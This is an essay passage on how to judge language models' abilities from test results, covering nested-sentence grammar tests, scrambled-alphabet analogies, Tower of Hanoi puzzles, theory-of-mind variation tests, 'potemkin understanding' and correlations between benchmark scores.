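In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 by comparing the probabilities it gave to the right and wrong verb. The models made almost no mistakes on the inner verb when it wasn't separated from its subject by a phrase such as "near the cabinet". With a three-word phrase like that added, they chose the wrong verb more than half the time in the condition where the inner subject was singular and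 the nouns on either side of it were plural. This is worse than guessing, so something was systematically misleading them. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all modern language models, fall short at processing that depends on nested structure. GPT-3, though much larger than GPT-2, also failed to beat chance in this condition.

Earlier work on an older type of network had given them a reason to expect this. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) reports that only a few of these networks' units carried information about whether a subject was singular or plural across the intervening words. Removing two of the 1,300 units pushed accuracy on plural subjects below chance when a singular noun came between the subject and its verb. The researchers predicted that a network with so few of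 these units could track only one distant subject at a time and so would fail on the inner verb, and it did. This is much better evidence of a missing ability than a low score alone, because the researchers based their prediction on how the network worked. But Transformers work differently, and Lakretz and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet understood how Transformers handle grammar.

Italian speakers did better than chance on such sentences, but they had received instructions, examples and feedback, while the models saw only the bare sentences. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes how Andrew Lampinen brought the models' treatment closer to the people's by putting either two or eight example sentences before each test. He tested versions of a model called Chinchilla with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Two examples contained less information than the people's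 instructions. With eight, both versions improved significantly, and according to Millière, Chinchilla then did better than people even in the hardest conditions. Lampinen also reanalysed the human results and found that people seemed to be near chance the first few times they met the difficult structures, even after training.

*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) cites the same experiments for almost the opposite conclusion. Even Chinchilla often fails at harder grammatical tasks, which may mean that models learn increasingly complex rules of thumb instead of a general rule. That is possible, but people fail at these tasks too. Linguists usually say that people know the rule but run out of memory, and Dentella's team likewise attributed people's wrong judgements to "performance factors". Anyone who explains people's errors this way needs further evidence before rejecting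 the same explanation for a model's errors.

Adding eight sentences to a prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so Chinchilla must already have had most of the ability it needed. Lampinen's result therefore undermines the claim that Transformers as such can't handle nesting. But GPT-2, which had at most 1.5 billion parameters, may really have lacked the ability.

Newer models do far better than people at understanding sentences with two levels of nesting, such as "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died". In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 both scored 98% on these sentences, while people scored 32.3%. GPT-5 scored only 46.8% on sentences that first lead the reader to a wrong interpretation, but people scored even lower, at 25.8%. People did poorly on both types of sentence despite knowing their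 own language.

### A scrambled alphabet

In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat the average person on new analogy problems. Some were like this one: if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become? The last letter moves two places, so the answer is MNQ.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that the models relied on their familiarity with the ordinary alphabet, so they repeated the test with scrambled alphabets. For example, in an alphabet that starts G R B M X K T, if GRB becomes GRX, then RBM becomes RBK, because X is two places after B and K is two places after M. People still did well, but the scores of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

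Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version also requires counting, which these models did poorly. A model that sees the relation but can't reliably work out which letter is two places after M in the scrambled alphabet will often fail anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that each problem needs three such look-ups. A model that always recognises the analogy and gets each look-up right with probability 0.75 would solve only 42% of the problems. With probability 0.95, it would solve 86%. When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run a program to do the counting, it solved such problems about as well as people.

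People also have to keep track of positions, but Millière and Rathkopf suggest that people have little trouble with this because they can look back at the printed alphabet. However, Lewis and Mitchell had found that the models could usually name the next or previous letter in a scrambled alphabet. This makes it less likely that the models failed because they lost track of positions, but it doesn't rule that out, since moving one place is easier than comparing two moves of two places each.

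The reply would be more convincing if Webb and colleagues had named counting as a likely problem before Lewis and Mitchell ran their test. But independent evidence indicates that models of this design count badly, and adding a counting tool, which restored the score, was the right kind of experiment. The models in dispute are now several generations old. Reasoning models can number the letters before they answer, which should remove much of the difficulty.

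### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on increasingly large puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks and 1,023 for ten.

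The models did well on small puzzles, but past a certain size their accuracy dropped to zero. As they approached that size, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting the correct procedure in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as evidence of a fundamental limit.

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus as an author alongside Alex Lawsen, who later said he had meant it as a joke and that it contained mistakes. It argued, among other things, that the models had run out of space to write their answers. The limit was about 64,000 tokens. If a move takes about ten tokens, a 12-disk puzzle needs about 41,000 and a 13-disk puzzle about 82,000. The limit could therefore explain failures only from 13 disks upwards, but the models' accuracy had already collapsed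 by about ten.

Small slips are a better excuse for the failures at ten disks. A model that gets each move right with probability 0.999 will complete seven disks 88% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time, and 15 disks practically never. With a probability of 0.99 per move, it completes seven disks 28% of the time and ten disks about three times in 100,000. So the score can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of understanding. Slips can't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew, though, and carrying out a long procedure without slips is a useful ability in its own right. Marcus, who thought the paper was very bad news for language models, conceded that many people also fail with eight disks, but answered that this is why we invented computers.

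The reply's objection to another puzzle was stronger. In this puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river under certain restrictions. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs can't get across. Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and counted the models' failures to solve them. Those failures aren't evidence about the models' abilities, because no solver could have succeeded.

But that doesn't account for the smaller cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, but was nearly perfect on the five-disk tower, which takes 31. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that it had seen few river puzzles of that size in training. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues later repeated both puzzles. When they used only river crossings that had a solution, models could solve cases with more than 100 pairs. Models still had trouble with towers of around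 eight disks, even when they could work through the puzzle a few moves at a time.

Models can also write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks. This avoids both the output limit and the slips, but it is weak evidence of reasoning because the program is a standard textbook exercise. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported that a system built on the small model GPT-4.1-mini had solved 20 disks in 1,048,575 moves without an error. The system split the task into single moves and had several copies of the model vote on each one. Systems built from language models can therefore avoid the collapse, though Meyerson and colleagues had put the strategy in the prompt.

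### What makes an excuse legitimate

Every test has a format, a time limit and a wording, so someone determined to defend a model can always find something to blame for a failure. If every failure is excused while successes still count, the claim that the model is competent cannot be tested. The definition of competence can make this worse. In their 2025 preprint, Millière and Rathkopf defined it as the capacity to meet a standard under "ideal conditions", which a defender could use to excuse almost any failure. The version published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026 has "fair testing conditions" instead, which is an improvement but leaves open which conditions are fair.

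Anyone who blames the test for a failure should name the factor responsible in advance, or at least have evidence other than the failure itself. Hu and Frank did this when they predicted that the harder format would reduce smaller models' performance more. The prediction could have been wrong, and they found no clear sign of the effect for the trick sums.

Removing the factor should also restore performance. A tester who tries enough changes will eventually find one that seems to work, so the successful change has to work on new questions too. If a model guesses on five questions with two options each, it has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right with any particular wording. If a tester tries 20 wordings and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one wording gives a perfect score is about 47%.

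The help must not supply the answer. A worked example can show a model what kind of response the tester wants, but it can also contain a pattern that the model only has to copy. Testers can check for this by using problems that differ from the examples in ways that matter. Chinchilla also coped with deeper nesting than anyone had tested in people, which helps Lampinen's case. Testers can also give the same help to a system that is known to lack the ability. If that system passes too, the help supplied the answer.

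Finally, people and models should get the same allowances when they are compared. If a model may use a calculator, the people should have one too. Shojaee and colleagues didn't report how many people can write out 1,023 moves without a mistake, so their results can't show that models are worse at it than people.

| Failure and excuse | Evidence apart from the failure | Does removing the factor help? | Does the model still do the work? | Same allowance for people? |
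|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about grammar are hard to answer | Yes, a prediction from child psychology | Yes, in most models | Yes | No, nobody can read a person's probabilities |
| Models had no examples of nested sentences | Yes, people had training | Yes, in Chinchilla | Mostly | Roughly |
| Scrambled alphabets need counting | Yes, models count badly elsewhere | Yes, with a program | Disputed | Disputed |
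| Ten-disk towers exceed the output limit | No, the answer should fit | Not clearly | No, if it recites a known program | Not tested |
| Six pairs can't cross the river | Yes, a mathematical proof | Yes | Yes | Yes, people would fail too |

By these standards, the excuse is conclusive for the six pairs, good for nested sentences and plausible for counting. The output limit is a poor excuse for the failures at ten disks, although a small rate of slips might be a better one.

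### When needing help is the missing ability

Whether a factor is auxiliary depends on which ability we are asking about. Counting, for example, is incidental to analogy but central to stocktaking. Millière and Rathkopf suggest that a failure counts against a system's competence if it comes from the same parts of the system that produce its successes, but not if it comes from other parts. The rule is sensible, but researchers can seldom apply it to a large model because they don't know which parts do what.

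A model's need for help matters most when we are judging its general intelligence, because that includes coping with unfamiliar tasks. A physics student who can solve any problem once someone tells her which law to use knows a good deal of physics, but she hasn't learned to choose the law. Similarly, a model that handles nested sentences only after seeing eight examples can process them, but it may be poor at working out what a new task requires. People got examples too, so this doesn't make Chinchilla worse than people at nested sentences. Needing such preparation would count against a model on tasks that people pick up without it.

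There is little reason to discount a model's result if the model decides on its own to number the letters or write a program, because that decision is part of what we want to measure. But if a person has to notice the problem and supply the remedy each time, as with the wording of the grape-juice question, some of the intelligence behind the result is the person's.

The line between a model and the help it gets is often unclear. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, ordinary computer code that writes the prompts, calls other programs and keeps track of the task. Meyerson's tower-solving system was a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, in an elaborate harness. The system's success is weak evidence of whether the model could solve the puzzle without the harness, and if the model failed without it, that wouldn't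 show that the whole system must fail.

Which of the two matters depends on what people will use. If a model sometimes gets sums wrong, that matters little to a hospital whose harness checks every drug dose with a calculator program, but it is a serious problem for a nurse who asks the bare model for a dose on her phone.

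## Telling a general ability from memorised answers

A model can also pass a test without the ability that the test is supposed to measure, most simply by memorising the answers. Ullman gives the example of a machine that has supposedly learned to multiply. It answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly, then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is just over 99%, but Ullman argues that nobody should report this as near-perfect multiplication.

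A machine that has only a stored table of single-digit products and one that follows a general procedure, such as long multiplication, will both get 5 × 5 right practically every time. A right answer to such a question therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1. If our credence that a machine has the procedure starts at 0.50, it should still be 0.50 after 100 right answers. The table has no entry for 213 × 261, so a machine that relies on it will almost certainly fail. If a machine with the procedure would fail with probability 0.02, a failure lowers our credence from 0.50 to about 0.02. The average score is misleading because it gives this question no more weight than each of the 100 that provided no evidence about which kind of machine we had.

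The correct answer, 55,593, would have been just as informative, since a machine with the small table could reach it only by a lucky guess. A machine that gave the correct answer might still have a bigger table. There are about a million products of numbers with up to three digits, and any phone could store them. For numbers with up to ten digits there are about 10²⁰, far more than a phone could store. A tester can therefore rule out a table by picking questions at random from a range too large to memorise.

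A person who knows long multiplication may well get 213 × 261 wrong in her head. If competent people without paper fail 70% of the time, a failure should lower our credence that she knows the method only from 0.50 to 0.41. The tester can give her paper or look at her errors. Someone who forgets to carry a digit usually gets an answer that is nearly right, and makes more mistakes as the numbers get longer. A machine that looks up answers in a table fails abruptly where the entries end. Using memorised answers isn't itself a sign of incompetence, since long multiplication combines products, such as 7 × 8, that most people know by heart.

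### Popcorn in a bag labelled "chocolate"

Ullman used the multiplication example to defend a variation test, which changes a solved problem in a way that should not matter to anyone with the ability. He was responding to Kosinski's claim that language models could reason about other people's beliefs. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), Kosinski gave several models 40 false-belief tasks like the one about Maxi and his chocolate. The 2020 version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, a version from January 2022 solved 70%, and GPT-3.5 solved 90%.

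In one of the stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 99% probability of completing the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". When the sentence was about Sam opening the bag, it gave "popcorn" 100%, so it also correctly identified what was inside. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would think the cat was still in the basket.

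Ullman changed each story in four ways. After each change, the character no longer had a good reason to hold the false belief, but GPT-3.5 still attributed it to them.

| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Probability GPT-3.5 gave it |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam can't read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told Sam about the popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
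| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is where John left it | 99% |

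Two crude rules, that people believe labels and that they look for things where they used to be, would produce all these answers. The same rules give the right answers to the original stories. Passing those stories therefore doesn't show a general ability, just as knowing that 5 × 5 is 25 doesn't show that someone can multiply.

Some details fit the rules less well. After the story with the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn by 58% to 36% when completing a sentence about what Sam loves eating. Ullman had at first reported the opposite, and traced the difference to an extra space he had accidentally typed in the story. An ability that fails because of an extra space isn't robust, but a tester can also cause a failure by accident. The story about Mark is not quite fair either, because it adds that neither man knows what happened in the room while they were away, which might confuse a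 careful human reader.

Kosinski responded by making his test much stricter. In the revised version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), each task has a false-belief story and three nearly identical stories in which the character's belief is true, for instance because Sam has looked in the bag. Each story also has a reversed copy, with chocolate in the bag and "popcorn" on the label. The model completes two sentences for each of the eight stories, one about the facts and one about the belief. It must get all 16 right to pass the task, so a model that always assumes the character is mistaken would fail every task.

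Before these changes, GPT-3.5 scored 90% and GPT-4 scored 95%. Afterwards, they scored 20% and 75%, a large difference that the easier test had not shown. But part of GPT-3.5's drop comes from the strict marking. A model that completes each sentence correctly with probability 0.9 will get all 16 right only 19% of the time, if its errors are independent. Kosinski compared GPT-4 with six-year-olds, but researchers usually mark children more leniently.

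He also gave GPT-4 the popcorn story one sentence at a time. At first it predicted that Sam would know about the popcorn. This prediction became less confident when the story mentioned the label, and GPT-4 predicted with certainty that she was mistaken once the story made clear that she didn't look inside. A model that had only memorised how such stories end would be less likely to change its answer at the right points.

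### What the altered stories measure

Ullman wrote eight variations of two of the 40 tasks, and GPT-3.5 failed them all. Kosinski thought this evidence was anecdotal. He compared it to pointing at a few white swans, which doesn't prove that there are no black ones or show how common they are. He was right that eight chosen examples can't measure a failure rate. But the dispute was about whether GPT-3.5 had a general ability, not whether it could ever solve a task. Failures on simple variations are evidence against a general ability, just as the failure on 213 × 261 is.

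Kosinski's other objection was that something other than a lack of theory of mind might have caused the failures. Underprivileged children once failed an item on an intelligence test because they didn't know what a regatta was, and GPT-3.5 might have failed because it didn't understand the word "transparent".

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues tested this explanation in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024). Natalie Shapira and colleagues had already made Ullman's changes to many of Kosinski's stories. They found that when the container was transparent, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8% of the time. Guessing between the two foods would have scored 50%, so something was systematically misleading the models. Pi and colleagues took 14 of these stories and added one missing inference at a time to see which would help.

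| Addition to the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks, and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

Explaining transparency made no difference, which counts against Kosinski's suggestion. GPT-4 improved greatly only when the story stated that the character recognised the contents. Pi and colleagues checked whether any extra sentence would have helped as much. GPT-4 scored 27% when the story said she recognised what the label read, and 56% when it said she visualised the contents.

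These results make it unlikely that GPT-4 only repeated the label whenever a story had one. But a story that says the character recognised the ice cream in the container nearly states what she believes. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that the step GPT-4 missed, from seeing something to knowing about it, is arguably a central part of theory of mind. They conclude that the models did more than match patterns but that their ability was less robust than people's.

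People also find these altered stories harder than Ullman had assumed. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people, and Pi and colleagues report that the people did fairly badly when the container was transparent. The models did significantly worse, but the human errors affect how much a model's failure should lower our credence that it can reason about beliefs. Suppose that credence is 0.30, and a model without the ability fails the altered story with probability 0.95. One failure would lower our credence to 0.02 if competent readers failed the story 5% of the time, but only to 0.12 if they failed it 30% of the time.

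Strachan and colleagues also found that both successes and failures can mislead. GPT-4 matched or beat people at recognising indirect requests, false beliefs and misdirection, but did poorly at detecting a faux pas, where someone says something awkward without realising it. Meta's LLaMA2 did better than people on that test. In follow-up tests, the researchers varied how likely the speaker was to have known what made the remark awkward. LLaMA2's advantage turned out to be illusory, perhaps because it tended to treat speakers as ignorant. GPT-4 could make the inference, but had done badly because it avoided committing to a conclusion.

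Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, acknowledge that Ullman's earlier "trivial" alterations are not trivial for people, and that a complicated story adds demands unrelated to theory of mind. The written form can mislead too. Someone watching Sam find a bag would hardly notice that she can't taste what's inside, but when a writer mentions it, the reader may suspect that Sam has to rely on the label.

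They think researchers disagree about theory of mind in models largely because they mean different things by it. Some mean that a model gives the same answers as people, and others that it infers a person's beliefs from their actions by the same kind of computation people use. Kosinski's scores are mainly evidence for matching answers, while critics like Ullman use altered stories to argue that the computation is different. Both sides could be right, because a model could match people's answers on the usual tests without matching the computation.

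A variation test is also hard to run twice. Hu and colleagues imagine a machine that multiplies with a table and adds an entry whenever someone catches it in a mistake. Its score keeps rising, though it never learns to multiply. Companies can do something similar by training a model on published failures, so Hu and colleagues recommend testing models that nobody can change after the test comes out. Ullman gave this kind of training as his reason for not publishing a systematic way of generating variations.

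In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) ask for tests that follow a radically different pattern from the familiar ones, rather than just changing the characters and containers. They also suggest that a model which attributes a false belief to someone looking at a transparent container has probably been trained on false-belief tasks. GPT-4's errors fit this, but people make the same mistake without such training, so the mistake can't be a very reliable sign of it. A test called AGENT comes closer to what they ask for. A system might first learn from scenes in which someone saves effort by crossing a bridge over a pit, and then have to predict that someone else will go through a hole in a barrier instead of walking round it.

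GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so their mistakes are not evidence about current models. Keller and Eisenmann still relied largely on studies of those two when they reviewed the subject in July 2026. If a new model passed Ullman's original eight stories, that would be weaker evidence of a general ability than it would have been in 2023, because the stories and their answers have been public since then.

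### Kosinski's dilemma

Kosinski's results led him to a dilemma, which Ullman restates. If false-belief tasks are a valid measure of theory of mind, we should accept that a model that passes them has it. If we don't accept this, we should also doubt that children who pass the tasks have theory of mind on that evidence. Kosinski chose to trust the tasks.

Ullman proposes trusting the tests for children while still doubting them for models, and Hu and colleagues support this with a good example. Animal researchers sometimes put a red dot on an animal's forehead and show it a mirror. If the animal touches its own forehead, they infer that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot would pass, but this wouldn't show that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is invalid for chimpanzees.

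We can consistently treat the same pass as stronger evidence of an ability in a child than in a model, because the strength of the evidence depends on how easily the test-taker could have passed without the ability. Suppose that a child who understands false beliefs passes a task with probability 0.9 and one who doesn't passes with probability 0.1. A pass should then raise our credence that the child understands them from 0.30 to 0.79. A model without this understanding may have read thousands of similar stories, so suppose its probability of passing is 0.8 without the understanding and again 0.9 with it. A pass should then raise our credence only from 0.30 to 0.33.

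However, Ullman's answer becomes less convincing as the test gets better. If Kosinski's controls reduced a model's chance of passing without the ability from 0.8 to 0.2, a pass would raise our credence to 0.66. Someone who still dismissed it would need to explain how a model could pass without the ability. Saying that the model has read a lot of stories isn't enough because, as Kosinski points out, children also seem to learn about other minds partly from stories and family conversations.

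### A machine with every conversation stored

Ullman cites an argument by the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that could pass Turing's conversation test without working anything out. A judge can type only finitely many things in an hour, so Block supposed that programmers had stored a sensible reply for every course the conversation could take. The machine finds the conversation so far in its memory and prints the next line. It would fool the judge, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

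The computer scientist Stuart Shieber replied that the table would be impossibly large. Even if the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks to choose from at each turn, the machine would need 1,000²⁷, or 10⁸¹, stored replies to get through 27 exchanges, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Shieber argued that the longest conversation such a machine could handle would be too short to be a proper Turing test. Anything that passed a proper test would therefore have to be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

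Block had anticipated an objection about his machine's size, and answered that it only had to be possible in principle because he was arguing about what intelligence is. I think he was right about that, and that Shieber was also right that size matters when we judge evidence from an actual machine. We can rule out that such a machine has stored every conversation, just as we can rule out a multiplication table with an entry for every pair of ten-digit numbers.

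Shieber's argument doesn't rule out a mixture of memorised passages and crude rules, which is what critics of language models usually suspect, because a rule takes up almost no memory however many questions it answers. The rule "people believe labels", for example, gives the right answer to every story about a stranger who finds a mislabelled, opaque bag. A million such stories would be no better than ten at detecting this rule, but one story with a transparent bag might reveal it, because the stranger could see what was inside.

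In 1985 the philosopher Daniel Dennett described the assumption that makes a short test worthwhile, which he called the quick-probe assumption. Under this assumption, nothing could pass Turing's test without also being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. He compared it to a test for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, you can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a certain elaborate French fish dish for lunch. The fish dish matters little in itself, but a city that has all these things will almost certainly have a great deal else.

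Dennett's test for a great city would stop working if a small town badly wanted to pass, because the town could hire some musicians, a few basketball players and a chef, and rent a cheap Rembrandt. Dennett thought this kind of preparation was no real threat to Turing's test, because the judge may ask about anything. A test with a fixed format is much easier to prepare for. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covers 58 papers on theory of mind in machines, and finds that most of the work so far has used false-belief tests. A developer could prepare a model for these tests unintentionally, since papers that discuss them can end up in the model's training text.

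### Potemkin understanding

Mathematicians and teachers often rely on short tests. A teacher checking whether a student understands haiku doesn't show her every poem ever written. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) sets out when a few questions are enough.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats a person's interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that sorts every possible example into valid and invalid, and writes *f*\* for the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. Someone might think the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5, and would then get every haiku wrong in the same way. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions that a person can answer entirely correctly only if her *f* is *f*\*.

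A model might misunderstand the concept in a way no person does, and the keystone may not catch it. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They argue that tests made for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people. This is a little too strong, because such a test might happen to catch a model's peculiar mistakes too. But nobody designed it to, so we can't assume it will.

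In their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the time when writing their own examples or editing existing ones, and about 28% of the time when judging whether an example was genuine. Mancoridis and colleagues report the second figure as a "potemkin rate" of 0.55 because they doubled the error rate on this task so that guessing would score 1.

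GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme. To measure how common this inconsistency was, Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce examples and counterexamples of a concept, then judge them in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, whereas OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning first, did so in under 2%. All these models are old now, and the difference suggests that the problem was more serious in some than in others even then.

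If defining a concept is like multiplying two single-digit numbers, where a model can easily have memorised the answer, then using the concept is like multiplying 213 by 261. Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter test that required some correct judgements as well as a correct definition. They found that passing it was only slightly better evidence than the definition alone that a model would get ten further examples right.

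The researchers did not give the same tasks to people. They say that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but they support this only with examples. Teachers often meet students who can recite a definition but can't apply it. For the psychology questions, models had to spot biases in posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists supplied the correct answers. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy might disagree with the experts about those posts. If so, a correct definition doesn't reliably show that a person understands a concept, and some of the models' failures are ones that people make too.

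### Whether the method has to be human

Critics sometimes argue that a model lacks an ability because its method differs from ours. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism, and think what matters is whether the method is general. A machine with an unfamiliar but general way of adding might even add better than we do, whereas a table of memorised sums would be no use for sums it didn't contain.

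Hu and colleagues would also reject the table, but they recommend testing whether models and people use the same computations. This is a sensible aim for psychologists who want to use models to learn about the human mind, but it seems too demanding as a condition for having theory of mind at all. We don't know exactly how people work out what others believe, and Hu and colleagues mention several competing theories. Perhaps we imagine ourselves in the other person's place, or work backwards from an action to the beliefs and goals that would make sense of it. If some people turned out to do one and some the other, we would still say that both groups had theory of mind.

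Their best reason for looking at the computation is that nobody can test every behaviour. If we know that a machine follows the rules of long multiplication, we can trust it with numbers we haven't tried. This is a reason to find out what method a machine uses, and a non-human method could pass that check. The red-dot robot fails because its method works only for red dots, not because chimpanzees use a different method.

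The charge of chauvinism doesn't apply to the argument about potemkins. Mancoridis and colleagues need only claim that a test designed around human mistakes may miss other mistakes, not that a model must think like a person to understand a concept. Someone who accepts that machines can be competent in their own way should also expect their failures to differ from ours. Students who can explain a rhyme scheme can nearly always tell when two words rhyme, so exams for students rarely check both abilities, but an exam for machines has to.

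## How far one result says anything about other tasks

Short exams work for students because human abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who does well on a vocabulary test is usually better than average at arithmetic too, so the test gives some evidence about skills it doesn't cover. People often reason the same way about AI, and conclude from the bathing suit mistake that GPT-3 must also have been poor at everything that seems harder than choosing what to wear. That conclusion is justified only to the extent that those abilities are also correlated in machines.

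Psychologists describe the connection with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. At 0, a score on one test is no guide to the score on another, and at 1 the two rise and fall in perfect step. Psychologists also convert scores to standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores spread around the average. Only about one person in 44 scores two or more standard deviations below average. With both scores in this unit, the prediction takes one multiplication:

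predicted score on the second test = correlation × score on the first test

Suppose someone scores two standard deviations below average on one test. If the correlation with a second test is 0.6, we should expect a score 1.2 standard deviations below average on the second test, and there is about a 93% chance that it will be below average. If the correlation is 0.1, we should expect a score only 0.2 standard deviations below average, and the chance of a below-average score is only 58%.

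*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) summarises research which found that people's scores on a wide range of mental tests have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50. A single statistical quantity, the general factor, accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences in people's scores. One very low score is therefore moderately good evidence about a person's other abilities.

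### Correlations between models

Ilić and Gignac looked for the same pattern in language models. They took published scores for 3,862 models, discarded near-duplicates, leaving 591, and compared these on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the differences. By the same arithmetic, a model two standard deviations below average on one test should be about 1.5 below average on another.

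The tests explain part of this. Many had hundreds of questions, and longer tests measure more precisely, which raises correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, and people's scores also correlate more strongly, at 0.55 to 0.60, when all the tests are verbal. Even so, models' scores correlate more strongly than people's in both comparisons.

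Newer studies find much the same. *Benchmark correlations*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a median correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), and 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the differences among 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) puts the share at 79.4% in a recent set of leading models.

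An earlier study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues found a weaker pattern. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the average correlation among their 29 models was 0.56, and the *ADELE technical blog* notes that they needed three factors where Ilić and Gignac needed one general factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also finds signs of a second dimension, though it was only just distinguishable from noise. Some models are better than their overall level suggests at tasks that require many actions, and worse at vision and perhaps mathematics.

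A high correlation across models doesn't have to mean that one ability supports another, because larger and newer models tend to do better on everything. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters. Epoch AI warns in *benchmark scores are well correlated* that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks that cover a long period.

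Release dates alone could produce a correlation like 0.73. If release date accounted for three-quarters of the variation in scores on each of two tests, and the remaining variation on one test were unrelated to that on the other, the correlation across all models would be 0.75, but among models released on the same day it would be zero. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies correlate because both increase with age, but we wouldn't expect shoe size to predict vocabulary among children of the same age. The result in *One Capability or Many?* comes from leading models, which suggests that dates aren't the whole explanation, but even leading models can differ in age.

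### Why a common factor doesn't make a model even

A correlation between two tests compares models with each other, so it can't reveal a weakness that all of them share. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on university exam questions, and 20%, 30% and 40% on puzzles about following a tangled line. The correlation is a perfect 1, because a model that scores 10 points higher on one test also scores 10 points higher on the other. Yet all three models score 40 points lower on the puzzles, which a six-year-old might find easier than the exam questions.

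The 591 models had real gaps of this kind. They averaged 74% on a test of identifying what an ambiguous sentence refers to and 18% on school maths word problems, although scores on the two tests correlated at 0.69. These percentages exaggerate the difference, because guessing would score 50% on the first test and close to nothing on the second. The models are also old. But the correlation does not depend on the size of the gap between the two averages.

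A correlation of about 0.7 between models' scores on different tests helps a firm choose between two models, because one that is far ahead on the tests the firm has seen will probably be ahead on others too. It is much less useful to someone who has seen a model make a mistake no adult would make and wants to know how it will do at tax law. If every current model makes the same mistake, this one is average on that question, so the correlation gives no reason to expect it to be better or worse than other models at tax law.

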